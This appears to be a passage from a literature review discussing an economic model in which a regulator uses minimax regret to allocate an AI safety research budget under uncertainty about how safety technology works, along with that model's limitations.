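Gan comes closest to testing choice under uncertainty. His regulator chooses a constant safety share before learning how productive research is, using minimax regret across 13 versions of safety technology, with regret measured as extra probability of catastrophe. At his main budget, in the ten versions where safety work does not advance capabilities, the chosen rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best rule on the same grid of options.

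The largest regret would disappear if the regulator knew whether safety work also advances capabilities, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. But the regulator only divides a fixed budget, and all 13 versions have the same returns to safety compute. None of these models tests how much the size of an AI safety budget should depend on the shape of the curve.
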